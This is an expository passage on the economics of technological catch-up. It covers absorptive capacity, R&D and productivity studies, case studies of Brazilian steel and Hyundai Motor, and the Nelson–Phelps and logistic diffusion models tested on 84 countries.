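Cohen and Levinthal combined two sources on American manufacturing. In a survey, R&D managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven sciences was to technical progress in their line of business. The Federal Trade Commission had collected figures on sales and research spending from 1975 to 1977 for business units, the parts of a company that work in a single line of business. The full sample had 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business.

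Cohen and Levinthal could not observe how hard learning was, so they assumed that it was harder in basic sciences such as physics and chemistry than in applied ones such as metallurgy and materials science. If their theory was right, research spending should rise more with the relevance of a basic science than with that of an applied one. In their main estimate, which covers 1,302 units that did research, a one-point increase in managers' rating of a basic science's relevance was associated with an increase in research spending of 0.189 per cent of sales, while the same increase for an applied science was associated with a decrease of 0.080 per cent. The difference was statistically significant under all three estimation methods they tried.

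Computer science did not fit the pattern, because it was classed as an applied science but had a coefficient similar to those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that firms needed to do more research to keep up with the field because it was advancing so fast. This explanation agrees with their theory, but they offered it after seeing the result.

Cohen and Levinthal made a similar comparison of the sources of outside knowledge. Universities had the largest coefficient, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. They had predicted this order, although not every difference between one source and the next was statistically significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, two of the four industries they could examine separately, firms did more research where more of their rivals' knowledge leaked out. Under one of the three methods,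 that result fell just short of statistical significance.

This evidence covers what firms spent on research, but not how fast they learned. If firms want absorptive capacity and research provides it, they should spend more on research where learning is hard. The spending pattern fits, but it has other possible explanations. Industries close to physics or chemistry may spend more because their experiments are expensive, or because the science is promising and a discovery would be worth a great deal. Even if managers spent the money in order to learn, they could have been wrong about its effect. Testing a theory of catch-up speed requires evidence on whether the firms or countries that did more research caught up sooner.

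### Research and the speed of catch-up

Arrow, an American economist, told a story about the jet engine that suggests prior knowledge might limit learning. Britain gave the United States its plans for the engine during the Second World War, and redrawing them to suit American practice took ten months, even though the Americans had plenty of engineers. *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2004) looked for the same effect in productivity figures. The working paper behind it, published in 2000, gives a fuller set of estimates.

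The data cover manufacturing industries in twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For each industry and year, the leader is the country with the highest TFP, and the question is what makes the others grow faster. With the symbols slightly rearranged, the equation is

$$\Delta \ln A_i = \beta\,\Delta \ln A_F + (\delta_1 + \delta_2 R_i)\,G_i + \rho R_i + \dots$$

where $A_i$ is the industry's TFP in country $i$, $A_F$ is the leader's, $G_i = \ln(A_F/A_i)$ is the gap in the previous year and $R_i$ is that year's R&D as a share of output. The remaining terms allow for worldwide shocks and for lasting differences between industries and countries. If R&D only produced inventions, $\delta_2$ would be zero. If it also helps an industry to absorb the leader's methods, $\delta_2$ should be positive, because research would then do more for growth where the gap is wider.

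The preferred version, which used 1,822 observations from 1974 to 1990, put $\delta_1$ at 0.068, $\rho$ at 0.418 and $\delta_2$ at 1.022, the last with a standard error of 0.344. On these estimates, an industry that did no research would cover about 7 per cent of the remaining distance to its long-run position each year, and half the distance in about ten years. An industry that spent 5 per cent of output on R&D, roughly the German level, would cover about 12 per cent a year and half the distance in five and a half years. The long-run position may be well below the leader's, though more research also raises it.

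The table shows what the estimates imply for manufacturing in five countries. It uses a version of the equation that also includes education, which has a similar effect to R&D.

| Country | Average TFP, 1974–90 (leader = 100) | Extra TFP growth per year from one more percentage point of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 99 | 0.42 points |
| Germany | 90 | 0.50 points |
| Japan | 70 | 0.71 points |
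| United Kingdom | 63 | 0.81 points |
| Finland | 52 | 0.95 points |

About 0.41 points of each figure come from innovation, and the rest comes from faster catch-up. The rise down the table follows from the form of the equation, so it is not separate evidence. The paper also lets the effect of R&D differ freely between 113 combinations of country and industry. The median effect was 0.17 in those close to the leader and 2.42 in those far behind. This matches the expected pattern and is more convincing than the rise in the table.

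Errors in the data could create the appearance of catch-up. If a statistician records too low a figure for one year and the right figure for the next, the industry seems to have been behind and then to have grown fast. Griffith and colleagues checked for this in a simpler model without R&D. They used the gap from a year earlier to predict the current gap, and catch-up came out slightly faster. R&D might also stand in for other advantages, such as good schools or open trade. When they added education and imports, $\delta_2$ fell to 0.77 but remained statistically significant.

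Kneller and Stevens (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity and Frontier Technology*, studied similar data, covering nine industries in twelve OECD countries from 1973 to 1992, and got a weaker result. They used a different statistical method, which estimates how far each industry falls short of what the best technology would allow. Education clearly mattered, but they described the evidence for R&D as "less robust". The estimated effect of R&D therefore depends to some extent on the method. Both studies also leave out poor countries, where catch-up matters most. Finland, at half the American level, was much closer to the frontier than most latecomers have been.

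### The dispute over measurement

Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009) report in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* that more than 600 journal articles had used the concept by then. The articles measured it in different ways. Some used R&D spending, and one study of drug companies used patents, new products and the firm's reputation. New products are a particularly awkward measure, because absorptive capacity is supposed to explain them. Abramovitz had the same trouble measuring social capability.

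In a harsher criticism, Peter Lane, Balaji Koka and Seemantini Pathak concluded in 2006 that researchers had reified absorptive capacity, taking its existence for granted and no longer stating the assumptions behind the concept. Researchers can then report that absorptive capacity improved performance when they have shown only that firms with large research budgets did well.

In 2002, Shaker Zahra and Gerard George tried to make the concept of absorptive capacity more precise. They divided it into acquiring knowledge, assimilating it, transforming it (combining it with what the firm already knows) and exploiting it. They called the first two potential absorptive capacity and the last two realised absorptive capacity. A firm may have much more potential than realised capacity if, for example, its engineers read widely but its factory never puts what they learn to use.

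Measurements by Lane, Jane Salk and Marjorie Lyles, summarised by Volberda and colleagues, partly support this kind of division. Recognising and assimilating knowledge affected how much a firm learned, while using it was directly linked to performance. One objection to Zahra and George is that Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 definition already included applying knowledge. Another is that Zahra and George's list omits recognising the value of knowledge, which removes lockout from the theory, or at least the part of it that concerns perception.

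Another response was to measure absorptive capacity between pairs of firms. Lane and Michael Lubatkin studied alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, and found that learning depended on how similar the partners were in basic scientific knowledge and organisation. This similarity seems to matter more for learning from a particular partner than the learner's research budget does. This fits the original theory rather well, because that theory was about related knowledge, and R&D was only a convenient stand-in for it.

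De Visscher, Eberhardt and Everaert (2020), in *Estimating and Testing the Multicountry Endogenous Growth Model*, estimated absorptive capacity without proxies for 31 economies from 1953 to 2014. They treated each country's TFP as a worldwide stock of technology multiplied by the country's capacity to absorb it. That capacity rose notably in Ireland, South Korea and Taiwan. An increase in capacity raised a country's level of productivity, but growth was faster only while the country moved to its new level. In a smaller sample of 21 countries, accumulated R&D contributed substantially to absorptive capacity. Education did not stand out, the reverse of what Kneller and Stevens found. The method avoids a poor choice of proxy, but it counts anything that lets a country get more out of world technology as absorptive capacity, including good banks.

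These approaches reveal little about what happens inside a firm. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, written about twenty years after the concept appeared, reports that over 10,000 works had cited it and states that the routines behind it "remain a black box". Volberda and colleagues also found that researchers had neglected how firms organise and reward their staff, and what happens when knowledgeable people leave.

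Cohen and Levinthal named manufacturing as a source of absorptive capacity alongside research, but neither their test nor the one by Griffith and colleagues measured what firms learned from manufacturing. This omission may not matter much for large American companies in the 1970s, but it matters for latecomers, many of which do no formal research. Measured by its R&D, Osaka Spinning would have had no absorptive capacity, yet it absorbed Lancashire's methods better than any other Japanese mill of its day.

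## The case that capability is built through production

Osaka Spinning learned mostly by running a mill. Starting in the 1970s, a group of development economists studied that kind of learning by visiting factories in Latin America and Asia and recording what the engineers did after the foreign suppliers had gone home. They concluded that a firm can buy a plant, but it gains the ability to run the plant well, adapt it and eventually replace it only through deliberate effort on the job.

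### What a Brazilian steelworks learned

Westphal (1982), in *Fostering Technological Mastery by Means of Selective Infant-Industry Protection*, described one of these studies, by Dahlman and Fonseca. A Brazilian company had opened its first steelworks under something close to a turnkey contract, in which the supplier builds the whole plant and hands it over ready to run. To raise output, its engineers looked for ways to get more from the existing equipment, and the company bought foreign technical help only where their own knowledge fell short. After seven years, the works could produce more than twice its original rating, with very little new capital and no extra workers. That is a productivity gain of at least 10 per cent a year. Some of the gain may have come from capacity the plant had from the start, since a builder can rate a plant cautiously. But the company later designed its own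 extensions and sold technical help to other steelmakers in Latin America.

Jorge Katz reviewed a large programme of similar studies in the region. Most of the changes the firms made were minor, such as clearing a bottleneck or coping with a new source of raw material, but they added up. John Enos had found the same thing in richer countries. He studied six petrochemical processes introduced between 1913 and 1943, and the small improvements made after each introduction cut costs more than the introduction itself had.

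Westphal thought the later improvements mattered even more to a latecomer. The inventor of a process has to understand it to make it work at all, but a buyer can start production without understanding much of it, so most of the buyer's learning is still to come when the plant opens.

### Capacity and capability

In the early 1990s Martin Bell and Keith Pavitt, technology policy researchers at the University of Sussex, described this difference as one between production capacity and technological capability. Production capacity is what a firm needs to make given goods at a given level of efficiency, including equipment, operators' skills, product specifications and the organisation of work. Technological capability is the additional skills, knowledge and outside contacts the firm needs to change any of those things. The Brazilian company had production capacity on the day its works opened.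 It could have doubled that capacity by ordering a second, identical works, but it would have been no better at improving either of them.

Bell and Pavitt argued that the skills needed to run a plant and those needed to design one had diverged since the early days of industry, because specialised engineers and equipment makers had taken over so much of the design work. The operators of a modern chemical plant can run it for years without learning how to design one. If so, production experience teaches less than it used to, and a latecomer today has to make more of a deliberate effort to learn.

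Sanjaya Lall, who compared firms in India and South Korea, used "technological capability" more widely, to cover running a plant as well as changing it. The term has that wider sense from here on. In *Firm-level technological capabilities (FTC)*, published by United Nations University, he arranged the tasks in a matrix. Investment capabilities are the skills a firm needs before a plant opens, production capabilities are the skills to run and improve the plant, and linkage capabilities are the skills to exchange knowledge with suppliers, consultants and laboratories. The table gives one task from each part of the matrix.

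| Level of difficulty | Investment | Production | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: routine work, learned from experience | Choosing a site | Preventive maintenance | Buying supplies locally |
| Intermediate: adapting and copying, learned by searching | Negotiating the terms of a technology contract | Stretching equipment beyond its rated output | Passing technology on to local suppliers |
| Advanced: risky innovation, based on research | Designing the basic process for a new plant | Inventing a new product | Licensing the firm's own technology to others |

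The foreign supplier did most of the investment tasks for the first Brazilian steelworks. The company's engineers started with basic production, then learned to get more output from the existing equipment, and only later took on investment tasks.

Investment mistakes can be expensive because they last. Choosing a site is one of the most basic investment tasks, and Ishikawa failed at it when he put Japanese cotton mills on rivers that ran low in some seasons. Careful spinning could not correct the mistake. Lall added that a firm's role in planning and equipping a plant affects how well it later understands the technology.

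A firm can hire contractors for many of these tasks, but Lall thought it had to keep a core of them in-house. A firm is unlikely to survive in an open market if it cannot choose its own equipment, maintain its machines, control quality or find reliable suppliers. He did not claim that every firm moves through the matrix in the same order, and he admitted that it can be hard to tell in advance which tasks are simple.

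### Why experience is not enough

In *Managing Technological Development*, Dahlman, Ross-Larson and Westphal (1987) argued that experience is important but that capability comes from conscious efforts, such as monitoring the plant, trying new things and following developments abroad. They therefore rejected a theory of learning by doing in which practice makes a firm better whether or not it tries. They put invention "at the fringe" of what a newly industrialising country needs. They also warned against trying to do everything at home, because some countries had pushed self-sufficiency too far and their productivity had suffered.

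The Latin American studies contain some evidence for this view. Several of the firms had years of production experience, like the others, but Westphal reported that they had made no appreciable effort to change their technology, and it had not changed.

Part of the reason is that a firm, according to Lall, knows a good deal about its own technology, less about the similar technology of other firms, and very little about dissimilar alternatives, even in its own industry. A manual describes a plant that works somewhere else, perhaps with different ore and a steadier electricity supply, so engineers have to find out by trial which instructions work in their own plant. Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, argued that a lagging firm could receive all the leader's blueprints and equipment and still perform very differently, just as two cooks with the same recipe do.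 This analogy doesn't test the claim, and better evidence comes from trials that compare training with machinery alone.

If learning takes effort, firms need a reason to make that effort. Getting a new plant running forces every firm to learn something. Beyond that, Lall thought competition was the most basic incentive and foreign competition probably the most powerful, though it can also destroy a newcomer before it has had time to learn. Firms in sheltered markets learned to make do with local materials and to stretch equipment for small plants. Only exporters had to measure themselves against the frontier, and they concentrated on learning to lower costs and raise quality.

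Alice Amsden made this pressure central to *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), a book on South Korea. England had industrialised through invention, and Germany and the United States through innovation. Countries that industrialised in the twentieth century had neither, so they had to compete using technology that foreign firms had already commercialised. Amsden argued that low wages were not enough and that firms also had to steadily improve productivity and quality on the shop floor. The Korean state subsidised them while they did so, but demanded results in return, often exports. Gerschenkron had described how banks and ministries supplied money and direction, and Amsden added a reason for the firms they supported to learn.

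Amsden credited Linsu Kim, a Korean management scholar, with distinguishing learning by copying from learning by apprenticing. An apprentice firm pays foreigners to teach it, while a copier works things out alone, as a small repair shop called Wonil Machinery Work did when it built its first rolling mill. Kim (2003), in *Technology Transfer & Intellectual Property Rights*, reported that Wonil's staff looked at another firm's imported mill, read the technical literature and drew on their experience of repairing machines. The literature alone would probably not have been enough for them to build the mill.

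### Hyundai Motor

Kim's best-known case, a study of Hyundai Motor, connects this work with Cohen and Levinthal's. *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning* (1998) divides absorptive capacity into what the firm already knows and how intensely it tries to learn. Kim later argued that effort matters more in the long run, because a firm that knows little but works hard at learning improves quickly, while a firm that knows a lot but relaxes lets its knowledge go out of date.

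When the Hyundai group founded its car company in 1967, it had experience of organising large construction projects but none of making cars. It had completed a cement plant in 1964 and begun building a highway in Thailand in 1965, according to *Hyundai Group*, an encyclopedia entry. The car company began by assembling Ford Cortinas. At this stage Korean carmakers built cars from kits of imported parts. Hyundai was therefore borrowing the design, most of the components and much of the method, and could learn mainly how to run an assembly line. Cho, Kim and Kim (2014), in *Korea's Automotive Industry*, a study supported by the Korean government, found that kit assembly also delayed the growth of local parts makers.

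Hyundai broke with Ford in 1973. *Once poorer than Malaysia, how Korea's car industry progressed further than ours?*, on the motoring site WapCar, reports that Ford wanted Hyundai to fit Ford engines into chassis made in Australia and export the finished cars. Hyundai decided to produce its own car, the Pony. It still relied heavily on foreign help. Giorgetto Giugiaro's Italian studio designed the car, Mitsubishi supplied the engines, and George Turnbull, a former head of British Leyland, joined as vice president with six engineers. But Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Pony Opens the 'My Car Era'* recounts that Hyundai's own engineers researched and compared possible suppliers and made the final choices. In Lall's terms, they were learning intermediate investment tasks that a turnkey contractor would have done for them.

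Kim attributed the pace of this work to what he called crisis construction, in which Hyundai's managers deliberately set goals that the firm could not reach with its existing knowledge. An external crisis, such as a fall in demand, may threaten a firm without making clear what its engineers have to learn. In a constructed crisis, the gap between what the firm can do and what it has promised is clear, so people know where to direct their effort. The break with Ford had this effect because Hyundai could no longer rely on another company's car. Its president, Chung Se-young, often said that the firm was doomed if the Pony could not climb Namsan, a steep hill in Seoul.

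Hyundai developed the Pony in two years and three months and began full production in December 1975, eight years after the company was founded. Its next major model, the Pony Excel of the mid-1980s, relied more on Korean technology and was aimed at the American market. Hyundai introduced its own engine, the Alpha, in 1991, according to *The Road to the Self-Reliance New Product Development of Hyundai Motor Company* (Hyun, 2002). By 1994 the company was making more than a million cars a year.

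Hyundai took eight years from its founding to produce its own model, about ten more to produce an export car developed largely in Korea, and 24 in all to develop an engine. These dates make catch-up look faster than it was. Poor quality was hurting exports to the United States by the end of the 1980s, and Cho and colleagues date the main improvement in quality to the 2000s. If catching up means building cars as well as the leaders do, it took more than thirty years.

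The state's role complicates Kim's explanation. The state lent Hyundai money very cheaply and restricted imports of parts that Korean firms could make. Its plan of May 1974 specified what carmakers were to develop, down to the style of the car. According to Asia Business Daily's dates, work on the Pony had begun some eight months earlier, so the plan cannot have started the project, though officials may well have told the company what was coming. The Pony took 43.6 per cent of the Korean car market in its first year, but that market was only about 25,000 cars, and a firm could do well in it without being near the frontier.

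Formal research played little part at first. In 1971, when Hyundai was still assembling Fords, Korea spent 0.32 per cent of its national output on research and development, compared with 2.68 per cent in 2000. Judging by these national figures, Korean firms learned to produce first and built up most of their laboratories afterwards.

### How long infant industries take

Economists call a new industry an infant industry if the country can't master its technology at once with existing skills. Governments often protect such industries from imports while they learn. Whether this protection is worth the cost depends heavily on how long the learning takes, which Westphal roughly estimated from the factory studies.

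He measured costs by the labour, capital and other domestic resources that a country uses to earn or save a unit of foreign currency. In several of the studies, this cost fell by around 10 per cent a year for the first five to ten years. He concluded that even an efficient infant industry might start with costs twice the competitive level and need up to a decade to bring them down.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive that estimate is. Suppose a latecomer's costs start at $k$ times the leader's and fall at a rate $g$ a year, while the leader's fall at a rate $f$. The time to catch up is then

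$$T = \frac{\ln k}{g - f}$$

With $k = 2$, a latecomer whose costs fall by 10 per cent a year takes about seven years to match a leader whose costs stay constant. If the leader's costs fall by 3 per cent a year, catching up takes ten years. Against the same leader, a latecomer whose costs fall by 5 per cent a year needs 35 years, and one whose costs fall by 3 per cent never catches up. A moderate difference in the rate of learning is therefore enough to determine whether catching up takes years or generations.

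Westphal's 10 per cent came from firms that were learning well. But *Assessing the performance of infant industries* (Bell, Westphal and Ross-Larson, 1984) found that relatively few infant firms in developing countries had kept up the fast productivity growth they needed to become competitive. So many were on the slower paths in the calculation, or had stopped learning altogether.

Protection does not seem to be a reliable cure. *Manufacturing firms in developing countries*, a survey of plant and firm studies, found some evidence that protection raises profit margins and lowers average efficiency. It also concluded that protecting "learning" industries was unlikely to raise productivity growth, though it called the statistical evidence on the spread of technology limited. These findings count against the hope that firms will learn if simply given time. They are less of a problem for Amsden,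 who thought protection worked only when the state demanded something in return.

The original studies also have a weakness. Westphal acknowledged that none of those he knew made clear whether the firms had become internationally competitive. The studies showed large gains in productivity, but a firm that starts with very low productivity can improve for years and still be far behind.

### The problem of chosen successes

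A theory built from case studies depends on which cases its supporters choose. Gehl Sampath and Oyeyinka (2008), in *Technological Capability and Development*, observed that most research had concentrated on East Asia's successes and much less had examined the firms and countries that were falling behind. Cho and colleagues, for example, write that many developing countries tried to build a car industry after the Second World War and that only South Korea succeeded. The Korean government backed their study, so they had some reason to say so, but even if a few other countries also succeeded, Hyundai's success was rare.

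Survivorship bias matters most for Kim's constructed crises. A historian who starts from Hyundai finds a bold deadline, hard work and then success. Other firms may have set equally bold deadlines and failed, but fewer people write their histories. Northvolt took orders for batteries it could not yet make well enough and went bankrupt. To show that such crises speed up learning, a researcher would need to know how often firms tried them and what happened to all of those firms.

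If researchers judge how hard a firm tried by how much it learned, effort will always explain learning. Abramovitz had the same difficulty with social capability.

The school has a partial answer, because some of its evidence concerns failures. The Latin American firms that made no effort and saw no change are one example. Another is an optical fibre project that two Korean cable makers began with a state institute after the American company Corning Glass refused to sell them the technology in 1977. They tested a cable that worked over 35 kilometres in 1983, but progress was so slow that the work eventually stopped. Kim pointed out that the project still helped Korean firms get better terms from foreign suppliers, but seven years of effort did not produce a working industry, which suggests that effort cannot always make up for missing knowledge.

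Comparisons within South Korea help a little too, because they hold the country and much of its policy constant. Hyun found that Hyundai's insistence on developing its own products set it apart from the other Korean carmakers. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Hyundai and Kia formed one group and foreign companies took over the rest. But the industry had built too much capacity just before the crisis, so debt may explain which companies survived as well as learning does.

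### What the theory predicts about speed

The best way to answer the objection is to make predictions before the results are known. Several follow from the case studies, though most are unstated.

A latecomer that buys a complete plant should be able to start production quickly but then need something like a decade to become competitive. Among firms with the same equipment, those whose engineers spend the most time measuring and altering their own process should become competitive soonest. This effort raises $g$ in the equation above. To remove the circularity, researchers could count the process changes that engineers try in the first year, before anybody knows which firms will succeed.

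Earlier experience in a similar industry should lower $k$, the firm's initial production cost. Westphal thought that very closely related experience could sometimes make a new industry competitive from the start. Reading and laboratory work without production should help much less, because what a firm lacks is mostly knowledge of its own plant.

The school does not share Gerschenkron's view that a larger gap makes catch-up faster. A firm further behind has more to borrow but also more tasks to learn, and nothing in the theory implies that it will learn them faster. Kim expected the pace to depend on the complexity of the technology and the firm's absorptive capacity. He thought coastal China, with its longer industrial history, might advance relatively fast from copying foreign products to making versions with new features.

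A plant that became competitive within a year or two, although its owners had no related experience and did little experimenting, would count against the theory. So would a plant that still produced at twice the leader's cost after its engineers had experimented hard for a decade under pressure from foreign competitors. The theory is much vaguer about how many engineers or trials a firm needs to get from 5 per cent a year to 10.

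## Does a wider technology gap speed catch-up or slow it?

Gerschenkron thought that a wider gap could speed catch-up, but the technological capability school did not. Economists have put similar ideas into equations. For a country far from the frontier, the predicted catch-up times can differ by more than a century, even with the same assumed ability to learn.

### Two equations for borrowing

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt profitable new methods earlier. Nelson and Phelps thought educated farmers got more out of farm journals and seed companies' advice, and so could better tell promising ideas from poor ones. A farmer who can't judge a new seed is wise to wait until a better-educated friend has succeeded with it. They admitted that family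 background might explain part of the pattern, since prosperous, progressive families could also afford more schooling.

They then applied the idea to whole economies. Let $T$ be the level of technology an economy would have if every new method spread at once, and $A$ the level it actually uses. They assumed that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,(T - A)$$

so the economy closes a fraction $c$ of the remaining gap each year, and $c$ rises with education. If $T$ grows at a steady rate, $A$ eventually grows at the same rate, however small $c$ is, provided it is above zero. Education determines how far behind the economy stays. If $T$ grows by 2 per cent a year and $c$ is 0.04, actual practice settles at two thirds of what is possible. If $T$ speeds up to 4 per cent a year, practice in the same economy falls back to half. And if technology stood still, even a poorly educated economy would catch up in the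 end.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft paper, adapted this equation to compare countries. They replaced $T$ with the productivity of the leading country and added a term for the follower's own innovation. With $B$ for the follower's productivity as a share of the leader's, the Nelson–Phelps equation becomes

$$\text{follower's growth} = g + c\left(\frac{1}{B} - 1\right)$$

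Here $g$ is the growth the follower would have without borrowing, and the rest of the equation is the growth that borrowing adds. Both $g$ and $c$ rise with education. The bracket measures the gap relative to the follower's own productivity. It equals 1 for a country at half the leader's level and 9 for a country at a tenth, and it has no upper limit. Benhabib and Spiegel regarded this as a formal version of Gerschenkron's argument.

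The logistic equation, which takes its name from an S-shaped curve, changes only the bracket:

$$\text{follower's growth} = g + c\,(1 - B)$$

The bracket is now 0.5 for a country at half the leader's level and 0.9 for one at a tenth. It can never exceed 1, so the follower's growth is at most $g + c$. The two equations give nearly the same result close to the frontier. For a country at 90 per cent of the leader's level, the brackets are 0.11 and 0.10, so data from rich countries are of little use in deciding which equation is right.

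A wider gap does not slow percentage growth in either equation. Even in the logistic equation, percentage growth is highest when the follower is furthest behind, but $B$ rises fastest at middling distances because a high percentage of a very low level is still a small amount. Suppose the leader grows by 2 per cent a year, $g$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.06. A country at 10 per cent of the leader's level grows by 6.4 per cent a year, which moves it less than half a percentage point closer to the leader's level. At 42 per cent, it grows by only 4.5 per cent a year but gains a full point. Above 42 per cent, the yearly gain shrinks again.

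In the logistic equation, a follower falls behind for good if $g + c$ is less than the leader's growth rate, whatever the size of the gap. For a wide gap to cause this, $c$ would have to shrink as the gap widened. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of lockout is closer to that, because each advance a firm misses makes the next one harder to understand.

### A worked illustration

The table shows how many years a follower needs to go from a tenth of the leader's productivity to half of it. As before, the leader grows by 2 per cent a year and $g$ is 0.01. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a particular country.

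| Value of $c$ | Nelson–Phelps equation | Logistic equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Never: settles at one third of the leader's level | Never: falls behind for good |
| 0.03 | 24 years | 142 years |
| 0.06 | 11 years | 48 years |
| 0.30 | 2 years | 8 years |

These figures come from subtracting the leader's growth rate from the follower's, which gives the growth rate of $B$, and working out how long $B$ takes to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. If $d$ is the leader's growth rate minus $g$, here 0.01, the follower eventually settles at $c/(c+d)$ of the leader's level under the Nelson–Phelps equation. Under the logistic equation it settles at $1 - d/c$, provided $c$ is larger than $d$. With $c$ at 0.30, both give about 97 per cent, so the equations predict different paths to almost the same final level.

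The value of $c$ can matter more than the choice of equation. The slowest case that succeeds takes 142 years. Switching to the Nelson–Phelps equation shortens that to 24 years, but keeping the logistic equation and raising $c$ tenfold shortens it to eight. Gerschenkron said little about what determines $c$, which the other two theories address.

The Nelson–Phelps column also implies very strange growth rates. The follower's productivity starts out growing at 28 per cent a year with $c$ at 0.03, and at 271 per cent with $c$ at 0.30. In Benhabib and Spiegel's data, the fastest growers, Singapore and Taiwan, averaged 4.3 per cent a year between 1960 and 1995. It is hard to imagine an entire economy improving by more than a quarter in a year because its managers have learned about better methods, though such a jump is easier to believe for a newly opened plant.

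One country's success cannot show which equation is right. In the same data, South Korea's productivity rose from about 25 per cent of the American level in 1960 to 61 per cent in 1995. If $d$ is again 0.01, the Nelson–Phelps equation reproduces that rise with $c$ at about 0.028, and the logistic equation does so with $c$ at about 0.062. To distinguish between the equations, researchers need data from countries at different distances from the leader and a separate measure of those countries' ability to learn.

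### Does copying get cheaper with distance?

The two equations rest on different assumptions about the cost of imitation. In a 1997 model, Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin assumed that this cost falls towards zero as a country's gap with the leader widens, perhaps because a country that has copied very little can begin with whatever is easiest. A country with a given budget can therefore copy faster the further behind it is. Benhabib and Spiegel showed that this assumption leads to the same qualitative result as the Nelson–Phelps equation, in which every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader.

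They then changed the cost of copying so that it still falls with distance from the technology leader but never below a certain minimum, which produced the logistic equation. A country with too little education faces such a high minimum cost that it can't copy fast enough to keep up, however much there is to copy.

Much of the capability school's evidence suggests that there is such a minimum, because a country still has to fit each technology to its local plants, however many others it has yet to adopt.

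The technology may also be wrong for the country. Benhabib and Spiegel cite a model by Susanto Basu and David Weil in which frontier methods do not suit a follower whose mix of capital and labour is very different from the leader's. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, give the example of early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, which were much easier to import than to use profitably. Engineers had designed them for other kinds of farm and other prices, and they often stood idle where credit, fuel and repair shops were scarce.

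Imam and Temple also give a counterexample, the spread of mobile phones in the Indian state of Kerala. Fishermen there adopted phones quickly and used them to compare prices at different markets before deciding where to land their catch. The phones solved a particular local problem and required little research or reorganisation. The minimum cost of copying therefore probably varies a great deal between technologies, and catch-up in the same country could follow something like the Nelson–Phelps equation for phones and the logistic one for tractors.

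### The test on 84 countries

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two equations with a more general one that includes both:

$$\text{follower's growth} = g + \frac{c}{s}\left(1 - B^{s}\right)$$

This is the Nelson–Phelps equation when $s = -1$ and the logistic equation when $s = 1$. As $s$ approaches 0, the borrowing term becomes $c\ln(1/B)$, which depends on the logarithm of the gap. Griffith and colleagues used this form in their study of research and catch-up in rich countries' industries. It falls between the other two. With $c$ at 0.06, the follower in the illustration would need 23 years. Countries can fall behind for good only if $s$ is above 0.

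The data covered 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Benhabib and Spiegel calculated TFP by giving capital a weight of one third and labour two thirds, and they measured education by the average years of schooling of people over 25. They treated schooling as something that affects learning because Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) had found that it helped to explain growth in TFP, but did not help to explain growth in income per head when treated as an ordinary input, like machinery.

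The main estimates of $s$ are 2.3 and 3.2, depending on whether the equation includes a constant, and both have wide margins of error. The draft contains ten estimates in all, some using average rather than initial schooling and some allowing for geography and trade policy. All ten are more than two standard errors above −1, the value in the Nelson–Phelps equation, so the evidence against that equation is fairly good, at least for whole countries. The evidence that some countries fall behind permanently is weaker, because no estimate is as much as two standard errors above 0, the value in the logarithmic form, in which no country does so.

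Benhabib and Spiegel used the logistic-type result to calculate how much schooling a country needed in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than America's. Their preferred estimate was an average of 1.78 years. Other versions gave thresholds from 1.29 to 2.75 years, but the one with a constant and 1960 schooling gave none because it implied a negative value of $g$.

*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2005) reports that 27 countries had less than 1.78 years of schooling on average in 1960. In 22 of them, productivity grew more slowly than in the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

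The text of the draft puts the number of countries that outgrew the United States at 49 of the 84, but its table of growth rates shows only 32. According to the table, 29 of the 56 countries above the threshold (excluding the United States) also fell further behind. That is 52 per cent, compared with 81 per cent of those below it. Schooling still seems to matter, but a country with enough of it had only about an even chance of gaining on the United States. Using data up to 2003, Di Liberto, Pigliaru and Chelucci similarly found in *International TFP dynamics and human capital stocks* that most of the 76 countries they studied did not catch up with the United States, though human capital helped.

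A country that falls behind for 35 years will not necessarily keep falling behind. Under the Nelson–Phelps equation, a country that starts above its long-run share of the leader's productivity loses ground until it reaches that share, which can take many decades. Niger fell from about 33 per cent of the American level in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1995, and Mozambique from 44 to 15 per cent. These declines do not show whether the two countries were heading for zero or for a low, stable share. Something other than slow learning may also have caused them. Imam and Temple cite their related work, in which war and debt crises help explain why poor countries stay poor.

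Benhabib and Spiegel acknowledged that counting the 22 countries was not a formal test. They had used the same 35 years of growth to estimate the threshold and to check it. When they added life expectancy, openness to trade, climate and other characteristics to the equation, the catch-up effect remained, but the direct effect of schooling became harder to detect, perhaps because healthy, open economies also tend to have more schooling.

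By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling, because a better-educated leader innovates faster and is harder to keep up with. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. If schooling alone determined catch-up, nearly every country in the sample should have been gaining on the United States, or at least keeping pace, from then on.

### How long countries stay far behind

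In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Imam and Temple studied whether AI will help poorer countries catch up. They sorted countries into four groups by productivity relative to the United States, then recorded each country's group five years later, without using either equation. Their data cover 1960 to 2015 and contain 1,097 five-year steps. The lowest group includes every country below 65 per cent of the American level, so leaving it is an early stage of catch-up for some countries and a fairly late one for others.

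About 11.4 per cent of the countries in the lowest group left it in any five-year period. If that chance never changed, the average wait to leave would be 5 divided by 0.114, or about 44 years. A modest change in this chance can therefore lengthen or shorten the average wait by decades.

Imam and Temple then looked for the level of human capital at which the pattern of movement changed most. Using an index based on schooling, they found the best split at 68 per cent of the American value. The expected time to leave the lowest group was about 65 years below that threshold and about 25 years above it.

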